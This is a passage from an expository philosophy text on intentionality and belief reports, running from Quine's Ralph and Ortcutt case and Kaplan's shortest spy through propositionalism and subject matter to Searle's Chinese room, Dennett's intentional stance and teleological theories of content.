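The upper form relates Ralph to a proposition, while the lower form relates him to a property and a man. In the lower form, Ortcutt's name is outside the sealed part, so we can replace it with any other name for him, and we can say that there is someone of whom Ralph believes this. Quine insists that this three-way relation is not an abbreviation for believing the proposition that Ortcutt has the property. If it were, the name would be sealed off again.

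With these forms, Quine can go through the story and say what is true:

- Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. *True.*
- Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy. *True.*
- Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy. *False*, since he would deny it.
- Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. *True.*
- Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. *True.*

Ralph can hold the beliefs in the last two reports without contradicting himself, because he mistakes one man for two. He would be contradicting himself if he believed of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy, but Quine does not allow us to combine the two reports into that one.

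Quine disliked propositions and properties, which he called "creatures of darkness", and suggested replacing them with sentences. Instead of saying that Ralph believes a proposition, we could say that he "believes true" a certain English sentence, even if he knows no English. Quine even allowed that a mouse that is afraid of a cat "fears true" an English sentence, a way of speaking he thought unnatural but not wrong. He later gave up the distinction between the two senses of believing, as Recanati notes, but other philosophers kept it and argued about when each kind of report is true.

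### The shortest spy

Suppose Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. Can we conclude that he believes *of* the man in the brown hat that he is a spy? Quine calls this step *exportation*, because it moves the name out of the 'that' clause, and he thought it was valid in general. The American philosopher David Kaplan, in *Quantifying In* (1968), gave a counterexample:

1. Ralph believes that there are spies, and that no two of them are the same height.
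2. So he believes that one of them is the shortest, and that the shortest spy is a spy.
3. There is in fact a shortest spy.
4. By exportation, Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy.
5. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

Quine wanted the conclusion to describe something that would interest the FBI. But Ralph only has an opinion about the heights of spies that almost anyone could share. If the argument works, there is no longer a vast difference between suspecting a particular person and believing that there are spies. The example would also work with order of birth instead of height, since, as Kaplan points out, no two people are born at exactly the same time and place.

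Kaplan thought the mistake was to ignore Ralph's own relation to the person. Any English speaker can put together the words "the shortest spy", so if it were enough to have a description that fits someone, we would all have beliefs about people we had never come across. Using "name" for any expression that picks out a single thing, he says that a name *represents* a person to Ralph if it meets three conditions:

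1. The name denotes the person, which for a description means that it fits them.
2. It is a name *of* that person for Ralph, meaning that the person played a suitable part in how he came to have it.
3. It is vivid enough for him.

Kaplan explains the difference between fitting something and being *of* it by comparing names with pictures. A photograph of one twin may look just like the other, but it is of the twin who was in front of the camera. A police artist's sketch from witnesses' descriptions is a picture of the criminal even if it looks nothing like him. But a sketch of Santa Claus drawn from a poem is not a picture of any real person, even if some man happens to look exactly like it.

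Vividness depends only on what is in Ralph's mind. A vivid name is the collection of images, names and partial descriptions that he uses to think of someone, when it is rich enough that we would say he knew that person if the person existed and fit. Kaplan can now define the 'of' report, with α standing for a name:

∃α (α represents Ortcutt to Ralph, and Ralph believes "α is a spy")

This blocks the argument about the shortest spy, because that spy played no part in how Ralph came to have the description. It also rules out acquiring beliefs about an unborn person just by introducing a name. Kaplan imagines declaring that the first child born in the twenty-second century will be named "Newman 1", and denies that this would let him have beliefs about the child.

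The vividness condition is for a different sort of case. When Sherlock Holmes examines a corpse, "the murderer" fits someone, and that person caused Holmes to have the description. Without the vividness condition, we could conclude, before Holmes has a suspect, that there is someone whom he believes to be the murderer. Kaplan says that as the evidence accumulates, the description may become vivid enough for the report to be true. This seems right about Holmes, but it means that the truth of an 'of' report can depend on how much detail we want. A detective who knows the murderer's height, shoe size and brand of tobacco might count as having someone in mind for one purpose and not for another.

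Kaplan's conditions allow some true 'of' reports about the shortest spy. Suppose Ralph suspects that a man he saw on a bus is a spy, and this man happens to be the shortest spy. As Cohen (2008) explains, Ralph then believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy, but this does not follow from his belief that the shortest spy is a spy. It depends on his separate belief about the man on the bus.

Kaplan also noticed a case that Quine's forms can't describe. Suppose Ralph no longer believes that the man at the beach is not a spy, but doesn't believe that he is one either. We want to say that Ralph is suspending judgment about Ortcutt, but we can't say that Ralph does not believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy, because he still suspects the man in the brown hat, who is also Ortcutt. Kaplan can say that there is *one* name that represents Ortcutt to Ralph and under which Ralph does not believe him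 to be a spy. Ralph may still believe it under another name. Burge replied that we don't need names, because we can refer to Ortcutt more than once, as "this man" in the hat and "that man" at the beach. This is grammatical, but it helps only if the audience understands that the two phrases match two ways in which Ralph thinks of Ortcutt. Once a believer has taken one thing for two, even an 'of' report seems to need some information about content.

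One of the two main alternatives to Kaplan's conditions, held by some philosophers including Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, is to allow exportation whenever the description fits something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally has general reasons for thinking that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. Brenda has been spying on this person, Bill, from her hotel room. Both women believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, but only Brenda seems to believe it of Bill. Those who allow free exportation have to say that Sally believes it of Bill too, and that Brenda's advantage is that she has more information.

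Recanati instead makes exportation depend on the kind of expression in the 'that' clause. It is always allowed for genuine singular terms, such as ordinary proper names and demonstratives like "that man", but not for a description used in the ordinary way. So if Ralph believes that Ortcutt is not a spy, we can conclude that he believes it of Ortcutt. If he believes only that the shortest spy is a spy, we can't conclude that he believes this of any particular person. This rule is simpler than Kaplan's. "Santa Claus" is an apparent counterexample, because it looks like a proper name but there is nobody for the belief to be about. Recanati answers that someone who reports a child's belief about Santa Claus is pretending to refer to a person, and that names from fiction are a problem for every theory.

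"Newman 1" seems a harder case for Recanati, because it is grammatically a proper name and its bearer may one day exist. He could say that it is a disguised description, since he holds that a thinker must be connected to a thing by perception, memory or communication to have a singular belief about it. But then whether exportation is allowed depends on this connection, and we can't tell just by looking at the grammar.

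### Do the reports mark two kinds of belief?

Recanati thinks there are two kinds of belief behind the reports. He calls a belief *singular* if there is some particular thing such that the belief is true if and only if that thing is a certain way. Ralph's belief about the man in the brown hat is singular, because it is true if and only if Ortcutt is a spy. Suppose Ralph also believes that the shortest spy is left-handed. The shortest spy is in fact Helen, but his belief would also be true if someone else were both the shortest spy and left-handed. Because it doesn't require any particular person to be left-handed, this belief is general, like the belief that whales are mammals.

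Searle denies that any beliefs are irreducibly *de re*. Bar-Elli (1994), in *Intentionality and Belief de re*, describes him as reclassifying supposedly *de re* beliefs as *de dicto* through their conditions of satisfaction. For Searle, only the reports differ. If I say, "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy," I commit myself to Ortcutt's existence and choose my own words for him. If I say, "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy," I describe how things look to Ralph and need not commit myself to anything about the man.

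We can support this by asking Ralph. If he tells us he believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, it would be strange to ask whether he also believes it *of* the man in the brown hat, because he has nothing further to look for in his own mind. Suppose that what he glimpsed was a hat stand in bad light. The 'of' report would be false because there would be no man, but Ralph would still call the FBI and tell them the same things. It is natural to conclude that his belief is the same in both cases. This fits Searle's general view, quoted in Richard Rorty's review of Searle's *Intentionality*, that a brain in a vat could have any belief that we have.

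Burge would reject this conclusion because he thinks two beliefs can differ even if they seem the same to the person who has them. He defends a form of externalism called *anti-individualism*, which according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* covers most mental states that represent things. The patient with "arthritis" in his thigh could not discover by reflection that he would have had a different belief in a different community. The conversation with Ralph is therefore good evidence about what he can tell by reflection, but it supports Searle's conclusion only if we already agree that what is inside him fixes the belief. Burge still has to explain why Ralph would behave the same way in front of a hat stand, and the obvious explanation is that something in his mind would be the same.

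Burge argued in 1977 that some beliefs depend on a contextual relation to a thing, such as seeing it, and not just on a description that the thing fits. We can sharpen his example of the man in the fog by imagining two observers in the same internal state. Each sees a different man approaching and thinks, "He is wearing a red cap." Only one of the men is wearing a red cap, so one thought is true and the other false. Neither observer can describe the man he sees well enough to single him out. Each thought seems to be about one man rather than the other because the observer is looking at that man.

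As we saw, Searle answers that each observer's content includes something like "the man who is causing *this* experience", so the description fits a different man in each case. One objection is that a small child can think that *that* dog bites without any concept of an experience or a cause. Searle can reply that a thinker doesn't have to be able to put a content into words. That is fair, but it makes it hard to know which contents a child has.

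A better objection is that "this experience" does not pick out an experience by describing it either. The two observers' experiences are exactly alike, so any description of one also fits the other. Each observer can think about his own because he is the one having it, which is also a contextual relation. Searle has shown that this relation can be to the experience rather than to the man in the fog, but not that a thought can be about a particular thing through description alone.

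Searle's claim that only the reports differ is right about grammar. We can report Ralph's suspicion of the man in the brown hat with either "that" or "of" without changing the suspicion. But Sally and Brenda differ in more than how we talk about them. Brenda has seen Bill, and her thought is tied to him in a way Sally's is not. Searle can accept this if he treats it as a difference in content, since only Brenda's content would include an experience of Bill.

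Philosophers still disagree about whether a singular belief could exist without its object. David Lewis took a middle position. Slater (1999), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, quotes him as saying that beliefs are in the head but that beliefs *de re*, in general, are not. On this view, when we say that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, we are describing both a state of Ralph's mind and his relation to Ortcutt. Similarly, a woman is a grandmother partly because of what her children have done, but no part of her is located in her children. This explains what Ralph has in common with the man fooled by a hat stand, and why only Ralph has a belief about a person. A committed follower of Burge will object that this view divides the belief in the wrong place. But both sides can agree on what makes the 'of' report true, which includes something outside Ralph.

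### Four distinctions on one example

The distinction between content and object is easy to confuse with three others. Ralph's suspicion of the man in the brown hat illustrates all four.

| Distinction | What it applies to | Ralph's case |
|---|---|---|
| Content and object | A mental state, which can have both | Content: that the man in the brown hat is a spy. Object: Ortcutt |
| 'That' and 'of' reports | The grammar of a report | "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" and "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" |
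| *De dicto* and *de re* | How we understand a report | Whether we may put "Ortcutt" in place of "the man in the brown hat" |
| Intentionality and intensionality | Mental states and sentences, respectively | His suspicion is directed at Ortcutt; some sentences about it do not allow us to swap names |

A 'that' report gives the content of a belief, but the belief can also have an object. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true on its *de dicto* reading, and the belief it reports is about Ortcutt. So we can't tell whether a belief has an object from the grammar of a report or from how we read it.

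A report's grammar also does not always match its reading. Suppose an FBI agent sees Ortcutt at a party and whispers to a colleague, "Ralph believes that he is a spy." This is a 'that' report, but the agent is using "he" only to indicate Ortcutt. Her report is therefore *de re*, since we can replace "he" with any name for Ortcutt without affecting its truth.

*Intensionality*, with an "s", is a property of sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A sentence is intensional if replacing an expression with another that applies to the same things can change whether the sentence is true. The *de dicto* report of Ralph's suspicion is intensional because replacing "the man in the brown hat" with "Ortcutt" can make the report false. But a *de re* report can be intensional too, in the part that gives the property. Suppose that all the spies in town, and nobody else, belong to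 a chess club that Ralph has never heard of. He believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, but not that he belongs to the chess club.

Intentionality and intensionality can each occur without the other. Ralph's glimpse of the man in the brown hat has intentionality because it is directed at Ortcutt, but "Ralph glimpsed the man in the brown hat" is not intensional, since it stays true if we replace the description with "Ortcutt". "Necessarily, the man in the brown hat, if there is one, has a hat" is true, but the same replacement makes it false, since Ortcutt might have gone out bareheaded. That sentence is intensional even though it isn't about anyone's state of mind.

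## Objects without propositions, and propositions without objects

Ralph's suspicion has a content, that the man in the brown hat is a spy, and an object, Ortcutt. Some mental states seem to have only an object. A man may love his daughter, fear the neighbour's dog, see a tree or picture a face. We can ask whom he loves, but it is hardly grammatical to say that he "loves that" something is so. Some beliefs have a content but no particular object. Someone who has followed Euclid's proof believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but this belief is not about any one number.

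*Propositionalism* is the view that every intentional state has propositional content, even states like love and fear that seem to be exceptions. Grzankowski and Montague write in *Non-Propositional Intentionality* that this assumption is so common that philosophers use "intentional attitude" and "propositional attitude" interchangeably. *Objectualists* hold instead that some mental states are directed at a thing without representing that anything is the case.

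### The case for propositions everywhere

Propositionalism is most convincing about wanting. "Max wants a bicycle" has no 'that' clause, but den Dikken, Larson and Ludlow argue that it contains a hidden one, roughly "Max wants that he himself have a bicycle". The hidden verb "have" would explain why "Max wants a bicycle tomorrow" can describe a desire he has today to have one tomorrow.

Another argument, which Mendelovici (2017) takes from Neil Sinhababu in *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects*, is based on behaviour. Katie and Tyler both intensely desire Bumper the goldfish, but Katie tries to adopt him and Tyler tries to eat him. If the content of both desires is just Bumper, we can't explain why they act differently. We can if Katie wants to adopt Bumper and Tyler wants to eat him. Paul Thagard objects that many animals want food although they can't represent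 themselves or relations, so the content of their desire must be *food* and not *I have food*. But a hungry dog that can see food through a window still wants to eat it, whether or not the dog can represent itself as the eater, so the goldfish argument seems stronger.

A more general argument comes from reasoning. If I believe that the ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed, and I learn that the bridge is closed, I conclude that the ferry is running. Logicians explain this inference as a relation between whole propositions. David Lewis pointed out that we sometimes need such relations to explain how mental states cause one another, and it is unclear how they could hold among a mixed collection of propositions, bicycles and unicorns. This is a good reason to give beliefs propositional contents. It is a weaker reason to give them to love, because the object of love can be a person, such as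 Cleopatra, and we don't use people as premises.

The last argument concerns things that do not exist. Suppose Jane hates the monster under her bed. This seems to be the same sort of state as hating a real neighbour, which looks like a relation between Jane and the neighbour. But hating the monster can't be a relation to the monster, because there isn't one. The philosopher Arthur Prior said that we have to give up one of these claims. A propositionalist can say that both states relate Jane to propositions, which exist whether or not the monster does.

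Grzankowski (2013), in *Non-Propositional Attitudes*, answers that a *representation* of the monster would do just as well as a proposition, and that it can be like a word rather than a sentence. But Jane hates the monster, not a representation, so he distinguishes hating from the underlying relation, which he writes as hating*. To hate the monster is to stand in the hating* relation to a representation of it. This removes the need for a proposition, but it leaves open how an empty representation can be of a monster, which propositionalists also have to explain.

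### Seeing a tree

In 1983 Searle wrote that visual experience "is never simply of an object". When I see a station wagon, the content of my experience is at least that there is a station wagon there. Jafarov reconstructs his main argument like this:

1. A visual experience has conditions of satisfaction.
2. Conditions of satisfaction are always that such and such is the case.
3. So the content of a visual experience is a proposition.

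Jafarov accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. We could describe the same condition as *the station wagon's being there*, which doesn't sound like a proposition. Even if we had to describe the condition with a 'that' clause, we would need another premise to show that the experience's content has the same form. Searle thinks that describing the content already describes the condition, but this gives us a 'that' clause only if we assume that the content is propositional, which is what he set out to prove.

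Searle's second argument is from grammar. Someone who says "I see a station wagon in front of me" usually means "I see *that* there is a station wagon in front of me", rather than reporting two separate facts, that he sees the car and that it is in front of him. Jafarov replies that if the two sentences mean the same, we could just as well paraphrase the second as the first and conclude that the content is never propositional.

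Tim Crane agrees with Searle that experiences represent the world accurately or inaccurately, but in *Is perception a propositional attitude?* he denies that this makes them true or false. Kalpokas (2020) sets out Crane's reasons in *Perception as a propositional attitude*. Accuracy comes in degrees, as when one portrait is more accurate than another, while a proposition is simply true or false. We can also negate a proposition or join it to another with "or", and we can't do this to a picture. For example, a painting of a bare mat is just another painting, not the negation of a painting of a cat on a mat. Crane thinks experiences are like pictures in this respect. Describing the content of a picture or an experience in sentences does not give that content the structure of a sentence.

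Kalpokas defends propositionalism by treating a picture as a set of propositions. A picture of his room represents that the desk has a certain shape, that the door is in a certain place, and so on. Each proposition is true or false, and the picture is more accurate the more of them are true. This shows that degrees of accuracy are compatible with propositions. But counting true propositions can't fully explain accuracy. If one drawing puts the desk a centimetre too far to the left and another puts it a metre too far, both get the position wrong, but the first is more accurate. Kalpokas could add propositions, such as that the desk is within half a metre of the window, until the more accurate drawing had more true ones. He would then be choosing the propositions to fit the picture, though, and Crane could say that this is what describing a picture involves.

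Both sides can accept that an experience can get things wrong, and for truth and falsity this matters more than whether its content has the form of a sentence. Fred Dretske describes a driver who sees a yellow station wagon so far away that it looks like a speck of dirt on the windshield. He thinks she still sees the station wagon because it is causing her experience, just as a photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera. Dretske concludes that we don't need contents to explain seeing. Jafarov replies that even this experience presents a thing with some colour and shape, which is enough for it to have content. If so, the driver's experience is of a station wagon, though its content doesn't represent it as one.

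### Love, fear and boredom

Searle returned to the question in a later essay, *Are there Non-Propositional Intentional States?* He grants that if John loves Sally, the content of his love appears to be just "Sally", but he argues that this love is made up of propositional states. As Grzankowski and Montague explain, he takes emotions to be agitated forms of desire, which typically contain a belief that causes the desire. John sees Sally and talks to her, comes to believe various things about her, and these beliefs cause desires. Each belief and desire has propositional content. The same account would presumably apply to hatred.

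Searle gave up propositionalism because he found a counterexample in boredom. Someone may be bored by a friend's constant complaints about the weather, or simply by the friend. Searle could find no proposition in the second case. On his view, boredom isn't an emotion, so there is no hidden desire to supply a proposition, and nothing would count as satisfying the boredom. He still holds that nearly all other intentional states are propositional.

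Boredom is probably not the only exception. A mother who loves her son wants him to be well and wants to see him, but after a quarrel she might stop wanting to see him and still love him. Even if love always comes with some desire, it doesn't follow that the two have the same content. Fear of a thing and fear that something will happen can also occur separately. A dog's owner may fear that it will bite a visitor without being afraid of the dog, and the visitor may be terrified of the dog while believing that it has no teeth and so cannot bite.

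Grzankowski asks when John's love for Bill is accurate, true, or satisfied, and the questions seem misplaced. He also notes that a person can think of the number seven without thinking anything about it. To think that seven is prime is to *predicate* something of it, meaning to represent it as having a property, which merely thinking of seven does not do.

Defining these states as the ones whose objects are not propositions would be a mistake, because a proposition can also be the object of a state. The policeman who thought that what the driver believed was false was thinking about a proposition. Someone might even have a favourite proposition, such as that two is prime, and liking it is no more true or false than liking a person.

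Grzankowski says that love has an object but no content, using "content" only for what makes a state true, accurate or satisfied. In the broader sense of how a state presents things, love can have content too. Lois Lane may love Superman and not Clark Kent, so her love presents him in a particular way, even though it has no content in Grzankowski's narrower sense.

Mendelovici thinks we can understand this debate in two ways, because we can ask two questions about a content. With furniture, for example, we can ask what it is metaphysically, or whether the thing in the living room is a chair or a stool. A content's *deep nature* is what it is metaphysically, for example a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be). Its *superficial character* is what makes it the particular content it is, and this character is propositional if the content represents that something is the case.

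The answers can differ. Suppose every content is a set of possible worlds, and the content of loving Eleni is the set of worlds in which Eleni exists. Then all contents are propositional in their deep nature. But loving Eleni still isn't representing that she exists, so the content of love would have an objectual character. Mendelovici argues that the debate is about character, and that we should settle it by introspection and by how mental states affect behaviour. She uses this to answer the argument from things that don't exist. The monster Jane hates doesn't exist, which raises a problem about what the content of her hatred is made of, but we can't infer from it whether her hatred represents that something is the case.

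This lets us take the cases one at a time, though Searle and Grzankowski still disagree about the character of love. The goldfish case is good evidence that desires are propositional, and the case of the dog's owner is good evidence that some fears are not.

### Maps

A town map shows where the bridge is. If the bridge is really half a mile upstream, the map is wrong, so unlike love it can be accurate or inaccurate. But it doesn't seem to be built like a sentence. Elisabeth Camp, whose chapter Grzankowski and Montague summarize, asks what it would take for a map to be propositional. She sets aside the theory that propositions are just sets of possible worlds, because on that theory almost any representation would count, including pictures and graphs. She thinks instead that the parts of a proposition combine in a way that has four features:

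- It is *digital*, taking a small number of separate elements.
- It is *universal*, since it can combine a wide range of elements.
- It is *asymmetric*. In "the bridge is closed", "closed" applies to the bridge and not the other way round.
- It is *recursive*, so we can apply it again to its own results.

A map's parts combine differently from a sentence's. If we move the symbol for the bridge a centimetre, we change its distance from the church, the station and everything else on the map at once. Sentences can also use recursion to express things that a map cannot. For example, no arrangement of symbols on a town map means that everyone who owns a boat owes money to someone who used to work on the ferry.

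A representation can therefore be accurate or inaccurate without having the structure of a sentence. But ordinary maps can't express some general claims that sentences can. Someone who knows only that there is a bridge somewhere in town can say so, while an ordinary map has to put the bridge in a particular place.

### Beliefs about nothing in particular

The belief that there are infinitely many primes, like the belief that whales are mammals, is about no particular object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* notes that such general beliefs are still true or false.

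We could say that the belief about whales has a kind of animal as its object, and that the belief about primes is about the set of primes. The second description is awkward, because someone can believe that there is no largest prime without ever having heard of sets. The largest prime can't be the object of his belief either. It is more natural to say that his belief is about *how the primes are distributed*, or *how many there are*. Philosophers call such a topic the belief's *subject matter*.

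Lewis proposed in 1988 that a subject matter is a way of dividing up the possible worlds. Two worlds go into the same group if they are exactly alike in the relevant respect. A belief is wholly about a subject matter if its truth never varies within a group. Suppose there are only two ways to cross a river, a bridge and a ferry, and consider just four possible worlds:

| World | Bridge | Ferry | "The bridge is closed" | "There is a way across" |
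|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | running | false | true |
| B | open | not running | false | true |
| C | closed | running | true | true |
| D | closed | not running | true | false |

The subject matter *the state of the bridge* groups A with B, where the bridge is open, and C with D, where it is closed. "The bridge is closed" has the same truth-value throughout each group, so it is wholly about the state of the bridge. "There is a way across" is not, because it is true in C, where the ferry is running, and false in D, where it isn't. Nor is it wholly about the state of the ferry, which is the same in B and D, because the sentence is true in B and false in D. But it is wholly about *how many crossings are working*, which is two in A, one in B and C, and none in D. So the belief that there is a way across has a subject matter, although neither the bridge nor the ferry is its object.

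Stephen Yablo, in his 2014 book *Aboutness*, adds the different *ways* a statement can be true or false. "There is a way across" can be true because the bridge is open, which covers A and B, or because the ferry is running, which covers A and C. These overlap in A, whereas Lewis's groups can't overlap, so Yablo can explain why the statement seems to concern both crossings. He also uses subject matter to define when one claim is *part* of another. "The bridge is open" is part of "the bridge is open and the ferry is running". But "there is a way across" is not part of "the bridge is open", even though it follows from it, because "there is a way across" is also about the ferry.

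Lewis's definition has trouble with the belief that there are infinitely many primes. This belief is true in every possible world, so its truth never varies within any group of worlds, and the definition counts it as wholly about the state of the bridge. Yablo's ways of being true help with some necessary truths, such as "Either the bridge is open or it isn't", because each way for that sentence to be true concerns the bridge. For the primes, we would have to distinguish between facts about numbers that all hold in every world, which groups of worlds are too coarse to do.

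### What truth requires

To be true or false, a state must set a requirement that the world meets or fails to meet. "The bridge is closed" does this by ruling out A and B. The bridge itself rules out nothing, and the same is true of anything that merely stands for it, such as a single word or a pattern in a neural network that corresponds to a single concept. A subject matter such as *how many crossings are working* divides the worlds into three groups, as a question does, but a belief must also specify which groups the actual world might be in.

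Brentano held that all belief affirms or denies the existence of an object, so believing that there are whales is really believing *in* whales. Uriah Kriegel defends this view by paraphrasing many kinds of statement in these terms, and argues that it lets us do without propositions. On his account, the commitment to existence belongs to the attitude of believing, not to its content.

If Kriegel is right, a sailor who believes in sea monsters and a captain who denies that there are any have attitudes toward the same object, but only one of them can be right. The ship's cook likes sea monsters, and his liking them is neither true nor false. So even on Brentano's view, whether a state is true or false depends on the attitude as well as the object.

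## Whether a machine can have content or an object of its own

Like the driver's belief, a road sign that reads "Bridge closed" says that a bridge is closed, is about that bridge, and is false if the bridge is open. But the sign has these properties only because people read English. Computers also produce sentences about bridges, and philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a computer could be about a bridge without anyone interpreting it.

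### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle distinguishes three cases, which Jafarov illustrates with Searle's sentences about thirst:

- "I am thirsty" literally describes a speaker who wants to drink. Searle calls the intentionality of this desire *intrinsic*, and others call it *original*.
- "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor for the lawn's capacity to absorb water. The lawn has only *as-if* intentionality, which for Searle is no intentionality at all.
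- "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" in French. The sentence really does have this meaning, but its intentionality is *derived* from that of French speakers.

Unlike the lawn, the French sentence has a content. When a computer prints that the bridge is closed, its sentence, like the road sign, has at least derived intentionality. Searle thinks a program can't give a computer more than derived intentionality.

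### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer that he didn't, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it contained general information about restaurants. Some people in artificial intelligence claimed that a program like this literally understood the story.

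Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that no program could do so just by being the right program. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands out "answers". He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell him from a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. We can set out the argument like this:

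1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shapes alone.
2. A person could follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean.
3. So following the rules would not give him any thought about the hamburger, or the thought that the man left it uneaten.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
5. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to give anything such thoughts.

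Searle writes that a program's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". We can say what they mean and what they are about only because the people who write and use the program interpret them.

This does not imply that machines can't think. Searle says that we are machines, and that a different chemistry from ours might also produce thought, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. Only the narrow conclusion, that programming a computer does not produce real understanding, matters here. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from the broader conclusion that human minds are not computational systems.

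Searle also points out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. But a simulated calculator gives real answers to sums, so some simulations do the same job as the original. To answer this example, Searle has to add that the calculator's "4" means four only to us, which is the point he needs to prove.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

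Some of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle replies that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and Searle argues that he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so nothing in the system would.

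The computer scientist John McCarthy rejected this step in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. McCarthy is right that Searle's inference is not valid in general, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's liver can weigh three pounds although the man weighs more.

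Searle's better reply is that we have only the system's good answers as a reason to think it understands Chinese, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. If turning inputs into outputs were enough, his stomach might count as understanding something too. So the systems reply leaves open that the system understands, but gives us little reason to believe it. We would need to know what McCarthy's other conditions are.

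The robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument suggests how a machine's symbols could have an object. If we put the computer in a robot with a television camera and arms, it could find hamburgers and pick them up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, such as Kripke's and Putnam's. Searle answers that he could take the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this, and he would understand no more than before.

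The robot reply is mainly about the object, and Searle overlooks this in his answer. On a causal theory, a thinker doesn't have to know about the connection that gives her thought its object. In the Twin Earth case, someone who knows no chemistry can think about H₂O. So the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot's symbol for hamburgers isn't about hamburgers. But a causal connection with hamburgers isn't enough to give the robot a content that is true or false. For that, it would also need a state that represents the hamburger as being a certain way, such as burned, and the camera alone doesn't explain how it could have one.

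### Dennett's stances

Searle grants that if a robot behaved just like us, we could not resist attributing intentionality to it until we learned that it was only following a formal program. Dennett holds that learning this would not settle whether the robot has intentionality.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. We take the *physical stance* when we apply the laws of nature to its circuits, and the *design stance* when we assume that it works as its designers intended and follow the steps of its program. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict in either way, so their opponents did better to take the *intentional stance* and ask which move was most rational, given the computer's goals and its information about the board. We take the same stance when we predict that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole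 and cheese at another will go for the cheese.

For Dennett, a thing counts as an intentional system only relative to a person who uses the intentional stance to explain or predict what it does. A state's content is whatever belief or desire makes the best sense of the behaviour, and its object is whatever that belief or desire is about. Mistakes are possible because we can attribute misinformation to the system. If a mouse runs toward a cat, for example, we suppose that it did not see the cat. He thinks it is misplaced to ask whether a computer *really* has beliefs, because we make the same predictions whether we call its states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

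Searle objects that everything in the universe obeys laws of nature, and so behaves as if it were following a rule. He argues that without a distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything would have a mind. Dennett answers with the example of a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we don't need to, because we can already predict from physics that it will stay where it is.

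Jafarov thinks this defeats Searle's objection. It does exclude lecterns, but it makes intentionality depend on what a predictor finds useful. Suppose Martian physicists could use the physical stance to predict everything we do. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, but it would be strange to conclude that, relative to them, we didn't have any.

Dennett also argues that our intentionality is derived. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that we are "survival machines", which natural selection designed to preserve our genes. If a robot's intentionality is derived from its designers, he argues, then ours is derived from our genes, whose intentionality is surely only as-if. Jafarov replies that this confuses two senses of "derived". People give a sentence its meaning by using it to communicate, whereas evolution produced creatures with intentional states without assigning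 meanings to anything.

Jafarov's distinction is right, but it supports the view that machines can have content of their own. The French sentence has derived intentionality because its meaning depends on how people use and interpret it, not just because people made it. A robot built to avoid holes in the road might go on avoiding them after all the people had died. Having had designers doesn't show that the robot's states are about nothing, any more than our evolutionary history shows that ours are.

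### Four theories of content without an interpreter

Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have tried to explain how a physical state could have content without anyone to interpret it. The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and goes into a state that cats usually cause. Intuitively, she mistakenly believes there is a cat. But if the state represents everything that causes it, its content is *a cat or a small fox is present*, and she is right. On this theory, nobody could ever make a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the unwanted "or" in the content.

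In Fred Dretske's information-based theory, a state *indicates* that something is so only if it is so and, given certain background conditions, the state makes this certain. So no state can indicate a falsehood. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it, like a stuck fuel gauge. Dretske says that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The object is the thing whose condition the state has the function of indicating, such as the fuel in the tank. The content is that this thing is in a certain condition, and the state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function.

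A state's function can be hard to identify. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them down toward low-oxygen sediment, which suits them. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets are working perfectly. Dretske suggested in 1986 that only creatures that can learn new ways to detect the same thing have states with definite contents, though he later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement.

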